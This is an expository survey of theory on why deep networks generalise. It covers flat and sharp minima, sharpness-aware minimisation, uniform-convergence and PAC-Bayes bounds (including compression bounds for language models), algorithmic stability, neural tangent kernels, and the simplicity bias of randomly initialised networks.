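Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis from inputs on a line to inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, where most of the volume lies close to the surface when d is large. They prove that the generalisation gap at stable minima still vanishes as the number of training examples n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), but that no guarantee covering all stable minima can be better than n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

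Halving the gap takes 16 times as much data at the n^(−1/4) rate. At the most optimistic rate for stable minima, it takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 10^15 times as much in 100 dimensions.

The guarantee weakens because sharpness averages over the training examples. A neuron with large weights raises sharpness a great deal if it responds to half of the examples, but only slightly if it responds to a few near the surface of the input ball. In high dimensions, the ball has room for a huge number of neurons that each respond only within their own small cap, and together they can fit noise while the minimum stays flat. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this neural shattering.

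In one experiment, a network of 2,048 neurons was trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in 10 dimensions. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around 2.2, each neuron responded to at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.105, close to the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was about 0.055. Because both settings changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the step size, but it shows that the flatness enforced by a large step did not prevent overfitting.

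The guarantee may be better for real data than for data spread uniformly over a ball. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove that if the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional pieces of the space, the rate is n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m instead of d. However, they also describe an extreme case in which the guarantee disappears.

### Flat minima that memorise

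The extreme case is data on the surface of a sphere. A flat cut can separate any point there from all the others, so a network can give each example its own neuron, which responds to no other training example. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues show that such a network, with no more neurons than examples, can fit any labels, including random ones, with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where n is the number of examples and D is the size of the largest label. For 50,000 examples with labels of +1 or −1, this bound is 1.00006, so the solution is stable under gradient descent for step sizes up to almost 2.

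Wu, Wang and Fazel point out that a classification network can fit its training data perfectly and be arbitrarily flat without generalising. Under cross-entropy, scaling up the outputs of a classifier with no training errors sends both the loss and the sharpness towards zero.

Even the flattest minimum can memorise the training data, depending on a detail of the architecture. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma study a ReLU network with one hidden layer and measure sharpness by the trace of H. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

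If the hidden neurons have no bias term, every flattest interpolating solution generalises, with a test loss of at most about d/n. If they have one, the flattest solutions include a four-neuron network that gets every possible input right. They also include a network that gives each training example its own neuron and outputs zero everywhere else, so it fails on every unseen input. A bias lets a neuron respond to only one corner of the cube of inputs. Without it, the boundary of the neuron's active region must pass through the centre of the cube, so the neuron responds to many inputs.

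The two networks have the same trace because, at a perfect fit, the trace equals 2/n times the sum over training examples of |∇f(x_i)|², the squared norm of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The formula does not involve unseen inputs. With a bias, each term is at least 2√(d + 1), and both networks reach this minimum on every training example. With d = 30, the trace is about 22.3 for each.

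Wen and colleagues also trained these networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, and compared it with gradient descent plus weight decay. They used 30 coordinates and 100 examples. Without a bias, both methods generalised perfectly. With a bias, SAM found a much flatter minimum but generalised far worse, and its test results deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs. In a network with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, SAM generalised almost perfectly. The flattest minima of that network again include one that memorises, so something other than flatness must have led SAM to a solution that generalises.

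### Where the flattest minimum is the right one

In some models, the flattest minima are the correct solutions. Wu, Wang and Fazel describe a proof of this by Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2024) for matrix sensing, in which a product of two factors must match a set of random measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix. For a d × d matrix of rank r, once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times rd, with high probability every minimum with the smallest possible Hessian trace recovers the matrix exactly. Minimising the nuclear norm needs about as many measurements.

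The advantage of flat minima shrinks with depth in diagonal networks, where each coefficient is a product of k weights, one from each layer. The flattest solution minimises a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to the power 2 − 2/k. With two layers the power is 1, which favours sparse solutions and recovers sparse targets. With ten layers the power is 1.8, so the penalty is close to the squared length, and recovery is poor. Weight decay, by contrast, favours sparse solutions more strongly as depth grows.

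### Flat minima without gradients

Methods that never compute a gradient can also prefer flat minima. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, study one that uses only values of the loss. At each step it draws a random direction u, evaluates the loss at w + λu and w − λu, where λ sets the distance, and moves along u in proportion to the difference. On average, the step follows the gradient of

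L(w) + (λ²/2)·trace(H),

plus smaller terms. The method therefore penalises sharpness all the time, and the penalty still acts after the loss itself has stopped falling. For convex and sufficiently smooth losses, they prove that it approaches the minimum with the smallest trace.

With λ = 0.1, the gradient-free method steadily reduced the trace on a 200-variable version of f(x) = a·w·x, while gradient descent left it almost unchanged. The trace also fell when the language model RoBERTa was fine-tuned with the gradient-free method.

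In that test, the preference for flat minima was stronger without gradients than with them. But the gradient-free method is still a local search, so we can infer little from it about a random choice among all global minima. Guess and check may also favour flat minima, since a random draw is more likely to land in a wide basin than a narrow one. If flat minima do generalise better, guess and check could benefit as well as gradient descent.

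### Sharpness and test error in trained networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether flatter networks have lower test error. Their main measure is the largest rise in training loss when each weight can change by up to a small fraction of its size, which removes the effect of rescaling the weights. They computed it with and without putting the networks' outputs on a common scale. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

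| Networks | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | Weak on ImageNet, negative on altered versions of it |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on output scaling |
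| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without output scaling |

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error, so these results are the most relevant to global minima. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better, but the pattern vanished when they compared networks across augmentation settings. Many of the transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold.

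Sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error, and higher learning rates gave flatter networks. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from random weights, but in fine-tuning it can damage features the model has already learned. For the CLIP models, a higher learning rate was associated with higher error on altered images.

Later studies reach different conclusions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which could generalise better and give better-calibrated probabilities. On synthetic data, sharpness rose as the boundary between categories became tighter, even for networks that generalised perfectly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds that flat minima may fail when training data are scarce.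 By contrast, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a measure based on the entropy of H's eigenvalues, which is unchanged by rescaling the layers, correlates strongly with generalisation. It also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

In a two-layer diagonal network, the sharpness measure that best indicates generalisation can depend on the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate that, for suitably scaled inputs, one rescaling-invariant measure of average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. A small sum suggests good generalisation if the target is sparse, but a small maximum is a better indicator if the target spreads its weight evenly. In 200 such networks trained on a sparse target, the average measure had a rank correlation of about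 0.8 with test loss, and the average and worst-case measures could rank the networks in opposite orders.

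## Bounds on the generalisation gap

Sharpness tracks test error in some experiments but not in others. Learning theorists try to prove inequalities that cap the generalisation gap with high probability over the draw of the training set. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is too high to rule anything out, such as a cap on the error rate above 100%. A bound can distinguish two global minima only if it takes different values at them.

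### One limit for every network

Suppose someone fixes a classifier and then tests it on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about half a percentage point.

Training reverses the order. It picks the network after looking at the examples, and with enough candidates some will fit them by luck. Uniform convergence deals with this by bounding the gaps of all the candidates at once. If there are N of them and each has a failure probability of δ/N, the chance that any fails is at most δ. The largest gap is then at most

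√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons has 1,209,866 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power 38,715,712, and the formula gives a bound of about 16 on the generalisation gap, which cannot exceed 1.

Counting settings is crude because many of them classify data the same way. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that networks of a given architecture can sort into two categories in every possible way. The gap is at most of order √(VC dimension/n). For ReLU networks with d layers of h neurons, this comes to about dh/√n, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) note in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. With five layers of 1,024 neurons and 50,000 examples, this is about 23, ignoring constant factors.

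Rademacher complexity measures how well the best network in a class can match random labels on the actual inputs. For classifiers f that output +1 or −1, and labels σ_i that are +1 or −1 by coin flip, it is

R = E[max_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i)],

and the gap is at most R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If the class can fit every random labelling, R = 1 and the bound is vacuous. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels came close to this, since they fitted at least 99% of them (with ten categories instead of two).

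Both quantities describe the whole class of networks. They are the same for every perfect fit, good or bad.

### Norms and margins

To tell networks apart, theorists turned to bounds based on properties of the trained weights. For a linear classifier with inputs of bounded length, the gap is at most of order 1/(margin × √n). The bound is lowest for the largest-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches.

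In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended the idea to deep networks, and so did Neyshabur and colleagues. In the version by Neyshabur and colleagues, the test error is at most the share of training examples with an output margin below γ, plus a term of order

(B d √h / (γ√n)) · Π_k ‖W_k‖ · √(Σ_k |W_k − Z_k|² / ‖W_k‖²).

The output margin is the amount by which the correct output exceeds the next highest. B is the length of the longest input, W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, Z_k is its initial value, and ‖W_k‖ is the largest factor by which W_k can stretch a vector. The bound is lower for networks that stretch their inputs less and whose weights stay closer to their initial values.

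Nagarajan and Kolter tested how such bounds change with the training set size n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of one and stopping when 99% of the training images had an output margin of at least 10. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose like n^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error by about 70% and raises the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds grew because of the weights. The product of the stretching factors rose in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights rose at least as fast as n^0.4. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with n.

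The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* cites experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which many of the complexity measures behind these bounds correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. Choosing the network with the lower bound would often have meant choosing the one with the larger gap. Looseness alone does not imply this failure, since a loose bound could still rank networks correctly.

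### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

One response to Zhang and colleagues' experiment was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which even this restricted version fails to explain generalisation.

Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is random noise in D dimensions, with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1. Its weights are then 2nu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

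With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label, splits up as follows.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier fits its training set, and it makes only about 4 errors per 100,000 new examples because the noise vector in a new example is nearly perpendicular to those stored from training. It misclassifies every training example if the noise is reversed and the signals and labels are kept the same.

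The reversed dataset is as likely as the original one because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound with 95% confidence may ignore 5% of all possible datasets, but these must be the same datasets for every classifier. The bound therefore ignores a dataset or its reversal in at most 10% of cases. In the remaining cases, it must hold for the classifier trained on the original dataset when that classifier is tested on the reversed one. This classifier gets every reversed example wrong but has almost zero error on new data. The bound is therefore close to 1, even though every classifier in the class generalises almost perfectly.

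Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and used SGD to train a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to classify them. Its test error fell like 1/√n as the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these points, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to reach the other sphere. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple at large scale and intricate close to the training data.

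Their proof covers two-sided bounds on the gap, but users only care whether test error is higher than training error. They show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed next, also fail in their setting. According to the essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, later attempts at purely one-sided bounds have had little practical success. The construction also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay.

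### Two repairs

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies the method to a stand-in for the trained model. For overparameterised linear regression, the paper proves that no class that contains the smallest-norm solution with reasonable probability has a uniformly small gap. The stand-in is the smallest-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It can't be computed in practice, but under benign overfitting it belongs to a class whose gaps all shrink to zero. The paper bounds the difference between the real solution and the stand-in separately.

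Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead consider only solutions that fit the dataset at hand. Reversed datasets then cause no trouble, because the classifier trained on the original does not fit them. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that every interpolating solution of length at most B has a test loss of at most

(1 + c) B²V/n.

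V is the total variance of the inputs, excluding a few high-variance directions. The correction c vanishes as n grows if the remaining variance is spread over enough directions. B must also be at least the length of the true weights.

In the earlier example of harmless overfitting, with 1,000 examples and a million directions of variance 0.0001, V is 100 and the smallest-norm solution has a squared length of about 10.8. Without the proved correction, which is still large at this sample size, the formula gives a limit of 1.08 on the test loss. The actual test loss is about 1.02, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. The uncorrected limit is four times as high for interpolating solutions up to twice as long.

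By this result, every interpolating solution with a small enough norm generalises, whether or not gradient descent would find it. Koehler and colleagues see this as support for the view that the smallest-norm solution generalises because of its low norm, not some other feature. Their proof relies on Gaussian inputs and a linear model, and they do not offer a counterpart for deep networks.

### PAC-Bayes

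PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") give up equal treatment of all networks. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior P over weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, typically a cloud around the trained weights. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

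where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over the same draws. It measures how far the data have moved the distribution away from the prior, in units called nats.

With a divergence of 5,000 nats, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm adds about 9, and the gap is at most √(5,009/100,000), or about 0.22. The formula does not include the number of weights.

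If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), so a divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a region with probability of about 10^-2171. For guess and check, the region is the set of weights that fit the data, so the bound depends on the prior probability of fitting the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* identifies this probability with the marginal likelihood of Bayesian statistics.

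A related bound applies to a single network h drawn from a countable list. As Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, it replaces N in the uniform bound with 1/P(h):

gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof assigns network h a failure probability of δP(h) instead of an equal share. If the prior assigns higher probability to networks with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits times ln 2. Wilson's method is to train a network with any optimiser, measure its training loss, and put the size of the stored file into the formula. With 50,000 examples, the file has to be smaller than about 18 kilobytes for the bound to fall below 1. The example network takes up 4.8 megabytes, so it would need to shrink by a factor of about 270.

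In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound for networks with many more weights than examples. They started from weights that SGD found when training a network to sort MNIST digits into two groups, then searched for the distribution Q that made the bound smallest. For one network, the bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the actual error of the randomised network was about 3%. With random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) later used compression to bound the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the bound for a network called MobileViT was 40.9%.

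Most of these guarantees cover a compressed or randomised version of the network rather than the one gradient descent produced. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) sets out to remove this limitation.

PAC-Bayes bounds can rank global minima, because the bound is lower for minima with more prior probability. But the ranking depends on the prior, and the theorem allows any prior chosen independently of the training data. In the two-weight example, a prior centred on (0, 0) favours gradient descent's solution, (0.8, 0.4), while one centred on (1, 0) favours the solution with zero test loss.

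### Bounds for language models

Large language models are far from fitting their training data perfectly, so bounds for them concern the size of the generalisation gap rather than the choice between global minima. The models' size makes them a hard test of the method.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the gap per token for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Let C be the length of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap is at most

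C ln V + √(2C) + S√C,

plus whatever loss the compression itself adds. S measures how much the loss varies from token to token.

In one illustration, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is compressed to 3 bits per weight, and the gap is at most 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the test loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats. The model then gives the correct next token in test text a typical probability of at least about 1 in 45, compared with about 1 in 7 on the training text and 1 in 50,000 for random guessing. For the open Pythia models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the bound improved as the models grew.

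*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model proposes samples of text from its own distribution, and a teacher model trained on real data selects the one the student trains on next. The description records only the teacher's selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree, because almost any proposal is then acceptable. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of selections can rebuild the trained student without the teacher.

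The description comes to roughly one bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight. Using one bit per weight in the formula of Finzi and colleagues reduces the gap in their illustration from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. The bound is tighter than one that assumes perfect compression to 4 bits per weight, and it tightens as models grow. Larger models needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach a given loss.

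Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster than the loss fell, and the bound was tightest after about one pass. This matches the usual pattern of gradual overfitting. However, the guarantee covers the student, and a model trained in the ordinary way gets a guarantee only through a student that imitates it.

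*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a version of the PAC-Bayes inequality that earlier compression-based studies of language models had not used, and finds that it gives the tightest guarantees in that setting.

### Stability of the training method

Algorithmic stability concerns the training method rather than the set of possible networks. A method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss on any input. The replaced example is test data for the network trained without it, so the average change in its loss after the swap equals the expected gap between test and training loss. If the loss changes by at most ε, the expected gap is at most ε.

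Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this idea to SGD. Imagine two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, on datasets that differ in one of their n examples. At each step, both runs usually draw the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is small enough, such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, they draw the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2ηG, where G is the largest possible gradient length. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the expected gap is at most

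2ηG²T/n.

With η = 0.01 and G = 1, each pass over the data adds at most 0.02 to the gap. After 50 passes the bound reaches 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

For non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, the guarantee requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, much faster than they do in practice. It also depends only on the steps and on worst-case properties of the loss, so it is the same for true and random labels. Networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had a generalisation gap of about 0.9, so a bound of this kind must be at least 0.9 for any training run long enough to fit random labels, even when the labels are correct.

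### Gradient descent can overfit where SGD does not

Without smoothness, full-batch gradient descent can be less stable than SGD. Amir, Koren and Livni prove this for convex losses with bounded gradients and weights of length at most 1 in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (2021). SGD comes within ε of the best possible test loss after about 1/ε² steps, each on a new example, while gradient descent can need about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, SGD needs ten thousand steps and gradient descent can need a hundred million.

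The result comes from a lower bound on how far gradient descent's test loss can exceed the best one. For T steps of size η on their hardest problems, the excess is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant ceiling. Large steps inflate the first term and small steps the second. The best compromise, η = T^(−3/4), leaves an excess of order T^(−1/4). An earlier upper bound by Bassily and colleagues matches this when there are enough examples.

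In one construction, each example carries a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit per weight. One part of the loss penalises moving a weight away from zero, but only on examples where that weight's digit is one. With far more than 2^n weights, some have the digit zero in all n training examples, so moving them is penalised on new data but not on the training set. Another part of the loss, too small to matter by itself, moves exactly these weights slightly away from zero, and a third part then pushes them further, one after another. Gradient descent therefore moves away from a starting point that was already almost optimal. Single-pass SGD avoids this because each step uses a new example.

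Even with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. On this problem, full-batch gradient descent reaches a worse solution than others available, including its starting point. But the problem needs a number of weights exponential in the number of examples, so it is a worst case and not a model of image classifiers.

### Training with noise at every step

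*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics and other Markov Processes* (Harel et al., 2025) applies PAC-Bayes to Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent in tiny steps with random noise added to each. The temperature, 1/β, sets the strength of the noise. A weak penalty on the weights offsets the noise, so that without data the distribution of starting weights, P, would not change.

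With data, the process drifts towards a resting distribution proportional to P(w)e^(−βL(w)), where L is the training loss. The divergence from this resting distribution never increases, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, so at any time during training the divergence from P is at most β times the average training loss at the start. Putting this limit into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a bound on the generalisation gap that does not depend on the length of training or the number of weights.

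An untrained classifier with ten categories has a cross-entropy loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. With β = 5,000 and 50,000 examples, the divergence is at most about 11,500 nats, so the error rates on training and new data differ by at most about 0.34. Less noise (a larger β) would allow a closer fit but loosen the bound, which exceeds 1 at β = 50,000. Because the noise never stops, the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of settling at a global minimum.

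### Very wide networks as kernel regression

For very wide networks, theorists can bound the test loss of gradient descent by comparing the network with a simpler model. Near its starting weights w₀, a network is almost linear in its weights:

f_w(x) ≈ f_w₀(x) + ∇f_w₀(x)·(w − w₀).

The right-hand side is a linear regression whose fixed features are the entries of the gradient ∇f_w₀(x). The inner product of the gradients for two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f_w₀(x)·∇f_w₀(x′), measures their similarity at initialisation. As the width grows, each weight has to move less to fit the data, so the approximation improves, and K approaches a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel. Training then amounts to kernel regression, in which the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

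Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove that, in this regime, the excess test loss of deep ReLU networks falls like

n^(−2β/(2β+γ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here β measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel can use. With β = ½ and γ = 1, the excess loss falls like 1/√n. No method can achieve a better rate on every target that meets these conditions. Earlier proofs of this rate covered only networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations.

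The required width is polynomial in the number of layers, the input dimension and n. With β = ½ and γ = 1, it grows at least as fast as n^7.5, so doubling the data multiplies the width by about 180. The theorem also requires gradient descent to stop after about √n steps of constant size, or 224 steps for 50,000 examples, so it covers early-stopped training rather than a global minimum.

Kernel methods already achieve the optimal rate, so the theorem cannot explain any advantage deep networks have over them. In the theorem, the features stay fixed by the random starting weights, whereas trained networks of ordinary size learn new ones. Wilson illustrates the difference with predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network can learn to represent them similarly. Kernel methods can also learn their similarity measure,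 but not when the kernel is fixed in advance, as it is in the theorem.

### Whether the existing tools are enough

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. In Wilson's view, theorists relied too much on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which penalise a model for everything it could fit, when PAC-Bayes was already available. A model can be arbitrarily flexible and still generalise well if it has what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a tendency towards simple solutions among those that fit the data.

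Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but it fits structured data with a smooth curve because the penalty leads it to use high powers only when low ones cannot fit the data. Wilson also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a kernel method that involves no gradient descent on weights.

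PAC-Bayes bounds also take different values for true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues require of any explanation of generalisation. Wilson thinks the biases of stochastic training can help but are not necessary. He argues that simple solutions take up a larger share of weight space in larger networks, so an optimiser would have to be adversarial to reach a bad solution.

The bounds depend on trained networks compressing well. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows a model's complexity is low but not why, and Wilson lists the stronger simplicity bias of larger models as an open question. The same bounds would hold if gradient descent were the reason networks compress well, and the optimiser would then matter a great deal. Wilson argues against this from experiments with full-batch training and guess and check, not from the bounds.

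*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* argues more broadly that a bound differs from a scientific explanation because it is a mathematical truth, which experiments can't refute. This seems too strong for bounds that use the trained network, because the size of the network's compressed file is a measurement that could have come out differently. But the objection does apply to the step from showing that a network has a low bound to claiming that this is why it generalises.

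### An upper bound on one solution

Even a perfect upper bound on gradient descent's test loss would not show whether its solution generalises better than other global minima. Suppose a bound guarantees that gradient descent's network has an error of at most 16%, while the best bound for another network that fits the training data perfectly is 100%. The other network may still have an error of 3%, because a 100% bound is compatible with any error.

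A low bound also does not show that the method used to find the network made it generalise better. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PAC-Bayes places no constraint on how one selects a hypothesis. The guarantee depends only on the hypothesis's prior probability and its performance on the training data, so guess and check would receive the same guarantee as gradient descent if it returned the same weights.

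Showing that the other global minima generalise worse requires a positive lower bound on their test loss, which the training data alone cannot provide. Any function that fits noiseless training data could be the target, in which case its test loss is zero. A lower bound therefore requires an assumption about how the labels were produced. In linear regression, for example, assuming standard normal true weights made an exact comparison possible.

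## Why a random fitting network can generalise

An assumption about how the labels arose also makes it possible to bound the error of a random choice among the global minima of a deep network. According to the volume hypothesis, guess and check will usually return a network that generalises well, although it tests only whether the network fits the training data. The case for this rests on three claims:

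- Random weights are far more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. Experiments support this for common architectures, but not for all.
- If random weights have a large enough chance of computing the target function, guess and check learns it from a moderate number of examples. This is a theorem.
- The functions that people want networks to learn, such as naming the object in a photograph, do have a large enough chance. Nobody has established this.

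*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) includes a further claim in its statement of the hypothesis, that SGD generalises well because it is more likely to land in the larger regions. This claim is about gradient descent and needs separate evidence.

### Random weights and simple functions

A uniform prior over weights favours some functions over others, because many more settings of the weights compute them.

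Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with random computer programs. Suppose a computer runs a string of 1,000 random bits and ignores everything after the first end marker. If a program takes up 20 bits, including the marker, any 980 bits can follow it, so a random string runs that program with a probability of at least 2^−20. For a 500-bit program, the bound is 2^−500. Both bounds stay the same if the string is a million bits long.

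Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(128 ln 2 × r), which is about 1.1% for the most common one. If this pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

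They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens strings with repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Changing the prior from Gaussian to uniform, or changing its variance, made very little difference.

They connect this with a general bound on the probability that a random input to a fixed, simple map produces the output f:

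P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f. The constants a and b depend on the map, which here takes weights to functions, but not on f. Earlier work found that the bound also describes how RNA sequences fold into shapes. The bound is only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that every simple function is common.

### How strong the preference must be

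A bias towards simple functions is not enough by itself for a random network to generalise, because complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If the probability of each function falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If each function's probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of functions with complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

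Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this with the same 2^128 functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used a network with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons, whose bias towards simple functions weakens as the standard deviation of its random weights increases. At a standard deviation of 1, the bias almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex functions.

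They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs with a variant of SGD and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD could not overcome the weaker preference. But the training runs also started from the same random weights, and large initial weights can by themselves lead gradient descent to poor solutions. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of the architecture's preference from the effect of the starting point.

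### Architectures without a simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a property of particular architectures. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many fully connected networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as an image. They measured complexity partly by the average frequency of the waves that make up this image, which is low for smooth functions and high for jagged ones.

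Almost every ReLU network computed a smooth function, whatever its depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the function's complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation removed the dependence on weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low in all the networks. Width did not affect complexity. The researchers suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because they bias networks towards functions that suit real data.

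They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only the size and shift of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it generalises so poorly that it is practically useless.

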